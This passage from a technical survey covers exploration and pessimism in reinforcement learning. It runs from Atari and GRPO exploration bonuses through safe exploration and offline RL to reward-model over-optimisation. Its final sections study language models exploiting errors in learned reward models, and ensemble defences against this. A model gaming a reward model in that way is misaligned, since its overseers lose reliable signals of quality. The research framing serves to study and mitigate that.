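| GowU, after PPO | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

The other methods' scores come from their original papers, so this comparison does not hold the learner fixed, whereas Taïga and colleagues' did. The uncertainty signal is still essential to GowU, since exploration of Montezuma's Revenge failed when Mhammedi and Cohan removed it.

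GowU uses RND errors to break ties, so only their ranking matters. Multiplying every error by ten would leave GowU's choices unchanged, but in an agent that trains on the sum of the error and the game's reward, the error would then far outweigh the reward. The ranking also has a known flaw, because RND can keep rating random-looking images as new however often the agent sees them.

GowU also relies on resets, which are available in a simulator but usually not on a physical robot. Losing a life during the search does no harm, so the method doesn't show how to explore where mistakes have serious consequences.

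### Answers that a language model never samples

Post-training with verifiable rewards has its own version of the Montezuma problem. The standard algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of responses to each prompt and checks them. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$ of 0 or 1, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation} + \epsilon}$$

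where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. If every response in the group is wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

A correct answer with a probability of one in a thousand appears in only 1.6% of groups of 16 samples. Training on other prompts might make it more likely through generalisation, but the algorithm has no mechanism for directing exploration towards it.

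Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, note that finding an answer of probability $p$ takes $1/p$ samples on average, so using larger groups to find rare answers requires a lot of computation. In their experiments, larger groups also did not always help. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 45.4% with groups of 8, 48.7% with groups of 32, and 45.1% with groups of 64.

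Their own method adds a short hint, such as the name of a theorem, to the prompt for some samples during training. Giving hints to about half the samples worked best. A smaller commercial model writes the hints without having to solve the problem. Groups of 8 then reached 48.9%. Hints picked at random worked better than the top-ranked ones, which suggests that variety mattered more than the quality of any single hint.

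### What the base model has to cover

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse how much exploration can achieve when the base model rarely gives good answers. They measure coverage by

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*_\beta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

where $\pi^*_\beta$ is the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. If the right answer has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy and nearly one under the best policy, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is about a million. Roughly, it is the number of responses one has to draw before a good one appears by chance.

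The analysis separates the number of responses that somebody has to score from the number that the model has to generate. Online DPO, a common method that samples from the current model, can need on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}$ scored responses. XPO adds an exploration bonus to the same training objective and needs only about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ scored responses, where $d$ is the number of features and $\epsilon$ is the permitted loss. With optimism, the number of scored responses therefore no longer depends on coverage.

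A good bonus can save a great deal of human labelling or slow proof checking, but it can't similarly reduce the number of responses the model has to generate. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm has to generate on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}$ responses, or $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$ if that is smaller, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward.

Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, explores by drawing extra responses from the base model and selecting informative ones to score. It needs few scored responses, and the compute it needs to generate responses is polynomial in $C_{\text{cov}}$. They prove that no method that explores only with the policies it trains, as XPO does, can match this in polynomial time.

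Exploring token by token can help if further assumptions about the value function hold. For example, if a model gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of one half, it produces the full answer about once in a million responses, but the coverage coefficient for each token is only 2.

These results all assume a linear softmax policy, which corresponds to a language model with every layer frozen except the last. Full training also changes the features, so the exact bounds don't carry over. The basic difficulty remains because a rare answer still takes many samples to find, even with a larger network.

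### Bonuses built from the model's own features

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists more than a dozen attempts to add exploration to language-model training, including entropy bonuses and RND. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) use the elliptical bonus in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*. Their feature vector for a response is the average of the model's last-layer activations over the response's tokens.

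The first test of the bonus involved no training. The model generated a large pool of responses, and the algorithm repeatedly picked the one least like those it had already picked. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this improved verifier efficiency, which depends on how many responses must be checked before a correct one is found, by over 50% on four mathematics and coding tasks. As in Foster and colleagues' theory, the method reduced the number of checks but not the amount of generation.

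The gains grew with the strength of the model and the difficulty of the question. The weakest model, with half a billion parameters, gained nothing or got worse, probably because its features were too poor to show which responses really differed. The bonus also failed on pools sampled at high temperature. This setting makes the output more random, and incoherent text can look novel without being more likely to be right.

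Tuyls and colleagues then added the bonus to the reward in GRPO. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the model was as likely to find a correct answer in 80 attempts as the ordinary GRPO model was in 256. Given many attempts, the ordinary GRPO model did worse than the untrained model, and the bonus prevented this.

However, the bonus compares each response only with the others in its current batch, because the matrix of past features is reset for each batch. The bonus therefore doesn't shrink as the model gathers evidence, and the third step of the regret argument has no counterpart. The bonus that Tuyls and colleagues tested is better described as a reward for diversity than as optimism about uncertain answers.

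### When a KL penalty cancels the bonus

In RLHF, some researchers build optimism into the reward model. They train it on human preferences as usual, but add a bonus for a high value of $\max_\pi J(\pi, r)$, the best KL-penalised objective that any policy could reach with reward $r$. The bonus is meant to make the reward model give high scores to responses nobody has tried.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that this formulation has no effect on the policy. Suppose a reward model adds 100 to its score for every response to a prompt, so that two responses scored 1 and 3 now score 101 and 103. The model fits human preferences equally well, because they depend only on differences between scores, and the bonus term rises by 100. But the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, so adding the same constant to every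 score leaves it unchanged. With some other divergences in place of the KL penalty, the bonus discourages exploration by favouring responses that the reference policy already gives often.

Li, Oh and Li concede that practical versions of earlier methods still worked, because approximations in those methods' code changed the bonus. They count XPO's implemented bonus as a special case of their framework, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB). A bonus satisfies GEB's optimism condition if it encourages a response more strongly the rarer that response is under the reference policy. The simplest version penalizes the model for the probability it gives to responses drawn from the reference policy.

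The improvements on general chat prompts were small. With Mistral-Instruct, the trained model beat the original in 78.4% of comparisons without a bonus, 79.7% with XPO, and between 79.7% and 81.0% with three versions of GEB. The gain was larger on mathematics when training excluded problems that the reference model could solve in two attempts. The average chance of a correct answer within 16 attempts rose from 56.9% to between 61.9% and 62.8%.

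This fits the claim that exploration matters most where good answers are rare. But a response can be rare because it is bad, and GEB measures only rarity, not the uncertainty about reward that justifies optimism in the tabular proof.

### A separate model to explore

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, tested how adding a novelty bonus to a model's reward affects the rest of the model. They applied RND to the model's internal activations and gave the bonus only for correct answers. Giving it for all answers made training unstable, because the model could earn reward for what they call "novel garbage". *ExTra* (2026) restricts its novelty reward to correct answers for a similar reason.

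Even with this restriction, adding the bonus directly to DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, slightly lowered mathematics accuracy on all three models they tried. It also lowered performance on general knowledge, logic and instruction following below the base model's. They argue that because the reward depends only on mathematics, damage to other abilities doesn't change the reward, and training doesn't repair it. The losses were modest in these short runs. None of the runs used a KL penalty, and the study doesn't show whether one would have prevented the damage.

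Their method, ExpDis, gives the bonus to a separate explorer model instead. A filter keeps the shortest correct solution to each problem, up to 500 per round. A student model first imitates these solutions, then trains using DAPO with a reward for correctness alone. The full version repeats this for several rounds with several explorers. The results below are for Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

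| Training | Correct in 1 attempt | Correct within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.4% | 73.8% |
| DAPO | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| DAPO, four times as many steps | 47.3% | 76.2% |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9% | 77.8% |
| ExpDis, full version | 51.8% | 83.0% |

The student kept its general abilities. Replacing RND with an elliptical bonus in the one-round version lowered accuracy by less than a point, so the separation seems to matter more than the choice of bonus. Without the filter, the student did slightly worse than plain DAPO on AIME 2024.

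The direct-bonus result contrasts with that of Tuyls and colleagues, who found that adding a bonus to the reward helped. They used a different model and bonus, and they reported training results only for mathematics, so their results would not show any loss of other abilities. The evidence for a direct bonus is mixed so far, while separating the explorer has worked in both Atari and mathematics.

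A plausible reason why separation is unnecessary in a table is that OptCMDP solves its estimated problem from scratch before every episode, so a bonus that has shrunk to nothing no longer affects the next policy. A neural network, by contrast, keeps the effects of every exploratory update in its weights, including side effects on things the reward doesn't measure.

### Optimism under a cost limit

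An agent that explores only for reward can end up in unsafe situations. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) try to keep optimistic exploration within a cost budget. Their algorithm, COX-Q, is off-policy, so the agent can collect data with a different policy from the one it is improving. To explore, COX-Q shifts the learned policy's action towards actions that score highly under an optimistic estimate.

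The direction of the shift depends on the predicted cost. If the predicted cost is within the budget $d$, the agent moves towards higher optimistic reward. If it is over budget, the agent adjusts the direction so that, by its own estimates, the step doesn't lower the reward or raise the cost.

COX-Q then limits the length of the step. Let $\eta$ be the full step, $\hat Q_c$ the mean predicted cost before the shift, and $s$ the rate at which that cost rises along the step. If $s$ is positive and the prediction starts within budget, the length is

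$$\eta^* = \min\left(\eta,\ \frac{d - \hat Q_c}{s}\right)$$

Suppose the budget is 10, the predicted cost is 8, and the prediction rises by 4 per unit of step. A full step of 1 would bring the prediction to 12, so the agent takes half a step. If the prediction is already over budget and the step would raise it further, the agent takes no step. It also lowers the maximum step length when recent costs exceed the budget.

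OptPess-LP tests a policy against the highest cost consistent with the data. COX-Q uses its critics' mean prediction, which leaves no margin for error. Even if the critics were as likely to overestimate cost as to underestimate it, about half of the steps that stop exactly at the predicted limit would exceed the true one.

In simulated robots with a speed limit, COX-Q kept the safety cost during data collection near or below the budget, especially from mid-training onwards. The other off-policy methods exceeded it on at least one task. Li, Kooij and Spaan also compared COX-Q with ORAC, whose optimistic exploration has no cost limit, in three simulated driving scenarios. During training, COX-Q had 1,123 to 1,794 collisions and off-road events per scenario, while ORAC had 3,215 to 3,837. CAL, which uses conservative cost estimates, had slightly fewer than COX-Q in two scenarios and about a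 third fewer in the other, but its final policies crashed more often.

The driving results come from a single training run per method, and the agents never came close to meeting their safety limit of 0.01. In the overtaking scenario, the trained COX-Q policy collided in 99 of 2,000 test runs. Each collision counts as 10 toward the limit, so the policy averaged about 0.5 per test run, roughly 50 times the limit.

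Li, Kooij and Spaan state that their derivation assumes accurate cost estimates, and they identify three situations in which the critics can't provide them. Early in training, there is too little data. COX-Q also trains all the critics on a pooled prediction, which can make them too alike, so they may give similar estimates even for actions unlike any in the data. When costs are rare, the critics tend to underestimate them.

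Rare costs caused the most trouble. In navigation tasks with scattered obstacles, the critics underestimated cost early on, and the agents exceeded the budget in both training and testing. Limiting the exploration step made almost no difference, because the step length depends on the same faulty prediction. If the critic predicts a cost of 2 when the true cost is 12, the formula still leaves 8 units of budget for exploration.

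## Does pessimism work in offline deep reinforcement learning for the reason the theory gives?

COX-Q's driving agents crashed many times while they learned. Offline reinforcement learning avoids such accidents by learning from a fixed dataset of past behaviour, such as driving logs or medical records. But the agent can't correct a wrong estimate by trying the action, so the theory replaces optimism with pessimism. Pessimistic deep methods score well on offline benchmarks, but several experiments suggest that the scores have other causes too.

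### Why a greedy learner goes wrong

Suppose the warehouse robot can learn only from old logs. They contain 400 runs through one aisle, with an average of 0.60 deliveries per run, and four runs through another, three of which ended in a delivery. A greedy learner compares 0.60 with 0.75 and always takes the second aisle. If that aisle's true rate is 0.50, the robot makes 0.10 fewer deliveries per run than it would in the first aisle, and it never corrects the mistake because it doesn't learn from new runs.

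This is common. An aisle with a true delivery rate of 0.50 produces three or more deliveries in four runs 31% of the time. If the logs contain ten such aisles, the chance that at least one looks better than the first aisle is 98%.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this problem spurious correlation. Each estimate is right on average, but the learner picks the highest one, and the actions with the least data have the most extreme estimates. An optimistic agent makes the same mistake online, but a few more visits correct it.

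### The lower-confidence-bound rule

The remedy is to subtract the bonus that an online agent would add. With a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ runs, the first aisle scores $0.60 - 0.05 = 0.55$ and the second $0.75 - 0.50 = 0.25$, so the robot stays with the first. This lower-confidence-bound rule ranks actions by the lowest value consistent with the data.

Jin and colleagues extend the rule to problems with many steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), works backwards from the last step and computes

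$$\underline{Q}_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) - \Gamma_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,\underline{V}_{h+1}(s')$$

where $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ are estimates from the data, $\underline{V}_{h+1}(s')$ is the pessimistic value of the next state $s'$, and $\Gamma$ is the penalty. With a stated probability, $\Gamma$ must be at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step at once. If it is, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

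$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

In the proof, the learned policy's true value is at least its pessimistic value. Its pessimistic value is at least that of the best policy $\pi^*$, because the algorithm picked the policy with the highest pessimistic value. The pessimistic value of $\pi^*$ is below its true value by at most twice the penalties along its path.

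The expectation in the bound follows $\pi^*$, so the data only need to cover one good policy. Earlier theorems usually required data on everything that any policy might do. In the example, if the first aisle is the best, the bound on the loss is 0.10, however poorly the logs cover the other aisles. If the second aisle is the best, the bound is 1, the most the robot could lose. The same argument works with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so the agent does nearly as well as the best policy that the logs cover well.

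For linear MDPs, $\Gamma$ is a multiple of the elliptical bonus, and when the data cover $\pi^*$ well, the loss shrinks as one over the square root of the number of recorded episodes. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. But pessimism isn't always the better choice on a particular dataset. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes that pessimism does better when the data often include the good actions.

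### Three substitutes for the penalty

Deep networks have no proven $\Gamma$, so deep methods use something else to discourage unfamiliar actions.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes how the value network trains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simplified version of its loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TD}}(Q) + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\nu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

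The first term is the usual error between the network's estimate and its training target. The second term lowers the values of actions drawn from another distribution $\nu$ and raises the values of actions in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. If the network assigns a value of 0.9 to an unrecorded action and 0.6 to the recorded one, the second term adds $0.3\alpha$ to the loss, and training narrows the gap.

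MOPO (model-based offline policy optimisation) trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next state and reward, then trains a policy inside this learned model. At each simulated step, it subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's uncertainty from the reward. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) reports that MOPO works best when simulated runs last only 5 to 10 steps, compared with 1,000 steps in a real episode.

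TD3+BC adds behaviour cloning, which means copying the recorded actions, to an ordinary deep algorithm called TD3. For a recorded state $s$ and action $a$, its policy maximises

$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - \left(\pi(s) - a\right)^2$$

TD3+BC does not estimate uncertainty. It pulls the policy towards bad recorded actions as strongly as towards good ones, whereas PEVI can move far from the recorded behaviour where the data support it. MOPO is the closest of the three methods to the theorem, but its ensemble gives a valid penalty only if the members' errors are sufficiently independent. All three methods require tuning the strength of the pessimism ($\alpha$, MOPO's multiplier or $\lambda$).

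### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

If these methods work by finding the best policy that the data cover, they should need the right rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, with random numbers, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms.

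Many of the agents still behaved well. The table shows the average number of steps, out of a maximum of 1,000, before a simulated robot fell over. Hopper has one leg and Walker2d has two. "Random" data come from a random policy and "medium" data from a partly trained one. ATAC is an algorithm proven to be pessimistic.

| Algorithm and dataset | Recorded runs | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward |
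|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC, Hopper random | 22 | 79 | 714 | 959 |
| ATAC, Hopper medium | 457 | 808 | 1,000 | 998 |
| ATAC, Walker2d medium | 840 | 977 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| CQL, Walker2d medium | 840 | 991 | 105 | 322 |

Li and colleagues explain the result by a combination of pessimism and biased data. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a CMDP that nobody wrote down:

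$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(\tilde r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}(c_{\mathcal{D}}) \le 0$$

Here $\tilde r$ is whatever reward the dataset contains, and the cost $c_{\mathcal{D}}$ is 1 for any state-action pair outside the data and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore tries to stay within the data for the whole episode, a tendency Li and colleagues call its survival instinct. The proof covers MOPO and several other algorithms.

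Staying within the data helps if the data have a positive bias, meaning that policies that stay within them also earn a high true reward. In the Hopper data, for example, recording stops when the robot falls. A policy that leads to a fall therefore reaches a state from which the data don't continue, and pessimism gives it a low value even if every reward is zero. Behaviour cloning doesn't account for this because it copies one action at a time, and a recorded action can still lead to such a state.

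Three details of the experiment make the result less surprising. Hopper's true reward includes a bonus for every step the robot stays upright, so survival is already part of the task. The team also removed the recorded falls before training on the wrong rewards, because falling would otherwise count as staying within the data. On the random Hopper data, removing the falls while keeping the true reward lengthened ATAC's runs from 79 steps to 567. Finally, the team used true scores to choose among up to four settings for each dataset and reward, so the true reward had some influence even on the "wrong-reward" agents.

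The failures also fit this explanation. In HalfCheetah, another running task, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so length doesn't distinguish good runs from bad ones, and agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour or behaviour cloning. On Hopper and Walker2d, they did worse than agents trained with the true reward when the data came from many policies and contained many ways to survive. More varied data thus raise the best achievable performance but make the agent more dependent on a correct reward.

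A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm maximises reward. Li and colleagues suggest also training on wrong rewards and calculating

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{\hat J^*}{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}})}$$

where $\hat J^*$ is the best known return and the other terms are the true returns of the wrong-reward agents. If the best return is 100 and the worst of these agents gets 80, the estimate is 5. If it gets 10, the estimate is about 1.1, and the dataset is a better test of learning from reward.

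Some researchers have adopted such checks. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same three wrong rewards to screen datasets. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports the score of an agent trained with zero reward as a reference point. It also warns that the reward has little effect on what offline algorithms learn when all the data come from experts.

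### When a perfect model makes the agent worse

MOPO's penalty is supposed to protect the agent from errors in its learned model, so a perfect model should make the penalty unnecessary and improve the results. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and changed nothing else. With no model error, the uncertainty penalty is zero in every method that uses one.

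The scores below come from D4RL, a widely used set of offline benchmarks, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The learned-model column reports MOBILE, a later method that also penalises model uncertainty.

| Dataset | Learned model, with penalty | True model, penalty zero | True model, RAVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |
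| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |

The score fell by more than 80% on five of the nine datasets. Sims and colleagues attribute the drop to the short simulated runs. The theory assumes full-length runs, but in practice each run starts from a recorded state and stops after a few steps. Some states can be reached only on the last of those steps. The agent uses the values of these states as training targets but never acts from them, so it never updates those values.

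Suppose the recorded states are squares 1 to 10 of a corridor and each simulated run lasts five steps, so the robot can reach square 15 only on the last step of a run from square 10. If the untrained network gives square 15 a value of 100, then with a discount of 0.99 per step the value of square 10 rises to about 95, and the robot learns to head for square 15 whatever the rewards are. Because the network generalises, raising the values of nearby squares can raise square 15's value again, and the estimates can grow without limit.

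In a small test problem, Sims and colleagues fixed the failure just by supplying the correct values at these edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training. On the benchmark, the value estimates grew so large that model error could explain them only if the simulated rewards were around $10^8$, but those rewards stayed below 10.

MOPO's penalty therefore seems to work largely by accident. Model uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be, so the penalty lowers the value estimates that cause the problem. Sims and colleagues' own method, RAVL, is also pessimistic, but about values. It trains several Q-networks and uses their lowest estimate as the target. It works with both the true model and a learned one. They caution that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks, and that model errors could matter more elsewhere.

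### Removing the penalty

If short runs cause the overestimation, longer runs should reduce the need for pessimism. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* with NEUBAY, an algorithm that has no uncertainty penalty and often simulates runs of 64 to 512 steps. With a discount of 0.99, the value estimate at the end of a run keeps 95% of its weight after five steps but less than 1% after 500, so an error in it matters much less in a long run.

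NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, close to the 83.6 of the best pessimistic method. Adding a small penalty hardly changed its average, while the largest penalty reduced it to 57.4. On some datasets a penalty still helped a lot, raising the score on Hopper medium from 54.2 to 105.8. On maze tasks, NEUBAY scored 28.8, far below the 64.9 of the best pessimistic model-based method.

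The algorithm is still cautious in one respect, because it ends a simulated run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. When Ni and colleagues lowered this threshold to the 90th percentile, the runs became shorter and the locomotion average fell to 22.5.

NEUBAY, from Ni and colleagues, handles uncertainty about the real environment by learning to adapt after deployment. In a two-armed bandit where the data cover only one arm, an agent heavily penalised for uncertainty always chooses that arm. NEUBAY tries the other arm briefly and keeps whichever is better. A bad trial in the bandit loses a little reward, but in a warehouse it could cause a collision. A method that matches pessimism on average reward therefore isn't necessarily a safe replacement for it.

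### Comparisons with equal tuning

It is hard to tell from published scores which form of pessimism works best, because researchers usually tuned their algorithms by running candidate policies in the real environment. Jackson and colleagues point out that the amount of testing varied between papers and was often unreported. For each of ten algorithms, they fixed a range of settings, trained 20 policies per dataset, and measured how good a policy one could select from eight of those policies with a limited number of test episodes.

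No algorithm did well on all nine datasets. The strongest were ReBRAC, a descendant of TD3+BC, and IQL, which trains its value estimates only on recorded actions. ReBRAC came first for at least one testing budget on five datasets, and IQL did so on four. MOPO and two other model-based methods did not beat behaviour cloning on any dataset outside locomotion. Jackson and colleagues left CQL out of their unified algorithm because they judged its performance too poor to justify its complexity.

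The two leading methods rely on staying close to recorded actions, and neither subtracts an estimate of model uncertainty. Uncertainty penalties may still be useful, though. When Jackson and colleagues combined MOPO's model with ReBRAC's policy training, the resulting method beat the other model-based methods on six of the nine datasets, so part of MOPO's weakness came from the algorithm around the penalty.

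A larger comparison makes any ranking look less certain, because tuning often changed the order. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tuned ten algorithms across 114 datasets and found that none dominated. Behaviour cloning, which often ranks near the bottom in published results, became much more competitive with tuning. *Guided Flow Policy* (2025) also found that a larger discount factor raised ReBRAC's score on one group of maze tasks from 81 to 95.9.

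Tuning also weakens the claim that these methods are safe because they learn offline. PEVI's theorem sets the size of the penalty before deployment, up to an unspecified constant. Choosing the penalty by trial on a physical robot is risky, as with ActSafe's penalty, because some settings will be too low. More testing doesn't always help. Jackson and colleagues found ReBRAC policies that did worse on average than others but had a higher best episode, and a few extra test episodes could make the selection procedure more likely to pick one of these policies.

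### When staying near the data is safe

Li and colleagues prove that if the data contain only safe states and some policy can remain within them, a sufficiently pessimistic agent visits only safe states with high probability, regardless of the reward. One can try to create such data by deleting unsafe steps.

They tested this on simulated navigation tasks by removing every recorded step with a cost and training ATAC on the rest. On a scale where 1 is the cost limit, ATAC stayed within the limit on five of the eight tasks for one type of robot, while the best specialised safe algorithm for each task did so on four. But ATAC went further over the limit when it failed, with a cost of 4.45 on one task. Those specialised algorithms never exceeded 1.51.

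Deleting unsafe steps from the data can leave states with no safe continuation. If every recorded run through a narrow passage ended in a collision, removing the collisions leaves data that lead into the passage and stop there. A pessimistic agent should avoid the passage if the data include another route and its network can detect where the data end, but networks can fail to detect this.

Without filtering, pessimism about reward does not protect against costs in the data. Suppose the warehouse logs come mostly from drivers who used the busy aisle, averaging 0.95 deliveries and 0.9 collisions per run. The lower-confidence-bound rule favours that aisle because its reward is high and well documented. To respect a budget of 0.5 collisions, the robot would also need a pessimistic estimate of cost, as in OptPess-LP, and enough data on the long route to establish that it is safe.

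Li and colleagues warn that an agent can keep the social biases in its training data even after someone relabels the rewards, because its survival instinct still leads it to avoid behaviour that the data don't contain.

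## Does pessimism stop language models from exploiting a learned reward?

A reward model learns from a fixed set of human comparisons, so training a language model against it resembles offline reinforcement learning. Training raises the probability of high-scoring responses, and some of those scores are high only because the reward model is wrong. Pessimism should help by lowering scores that are uncertain given the comparisons. In experiments, it helps against only some of the reward model's errors.

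### Measuring over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation directly would require paying people to rate responses throughout training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with a large reward model. This 6-billion-parameter "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" models on most of these labels, optimised a language model against a proxy, and scored its responses with the gold model.

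They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a' - b' \ln d)$$

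The constants $a$ and $a'$ describe the early gain, and $b$ and $b'$ the damage from over-optimisation. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, best-of-N peaks at a divergence of 4, or about 150 samples, and the gain is gone at a divergence of 16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. With such errors, optimisation would partly select responses that the proxy overrated by chance, but the gold score would still rise with the proxy score. The proxy must therefore make errors of a different kind, such as unusually large ones on unusual responses.

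The amount of data also limits how far optimisation can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain $G$ satisfies

$$G \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards, and $p$ the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ random draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$. Once $K$ passes about $\ln(pM)$, moving further from the reference policy can't add anything that the data support. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million roughly doubles the useful divergence and raises the gain by only about 40%.

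The model assumes that the rewards of different responses are unrelated, so comparing two responses provides no information about others like them. Even so, the square-root-of-logarithm form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

### Three ways to combine reward models

The usual way to make a reward model pessimistic is to train several and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules for doing this: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance. Suppose four reward models each score three answers to one prompt, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

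| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 2 | **8** | 2 | 2 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | **5** | 5 |
| C | 7, 7, 6, 4 | 6 | 4 | **5.25** |

Each rule picks a different answer. If A is fluent nonsense that only the fourth model scored correctly, the mean picks the worst answer. If A is excellent and the fourth model is faulty, the other two rules reject the best answer. The minimum protects against an overrated answer as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it.

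Another answer, D, is long and well formatted but has no useful content. The models score it 9, 9, 9 and 8, and all three rules pick it. The variance is so small that $\lambda$ would have to exceed 20 for B to beat D, and if all four scores were 9, no value of $\lambda$ would be large enough.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They replace the single score with a distribution and let an imaginary adversary shift it towards low rewards, at a price of $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence. For $m$ equally weighted members with scores $r_i$, the resulting reward is

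$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

The formula gives the mean score when $\beta$ is very large and the minimum when $\beta$ is very small. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it becomes the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance, with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the coefficient of the KL penalty for $\beta$, which removes the need to tune $\lambda$. *Tulu 3* uses a coefficient of 0.05, which would make $\lambda$ 10.

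The paper reports no experiments, and the suggested value depends on the ensemble's calibration. If the ensemble's spread is a tenth of its true error, the variance and the penalty are both a hundredth of what they should be. The normal approximation can also penalize too heavily. With $\beta = 0.5$, it gives answer A a reward of −4, although no member scored A below 2 and the exact formula gives 2.7. With only five members, the variance estimate also has a typical error of about 71%.

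### Where the gains from ensembles came from

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the members of an ensemble differ enough to expose one another's errors. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed and, with it, the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per task and size. A "pretrain ensemble" combined five models from different pretraining runs, and a "finetune ensemble" combined five from the same pretraining run.

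Taking a minimum or median across reward models requires their scores to share a common scale. Human comparisons don't provide one, because they determine only the differences between scores. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that pulled the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

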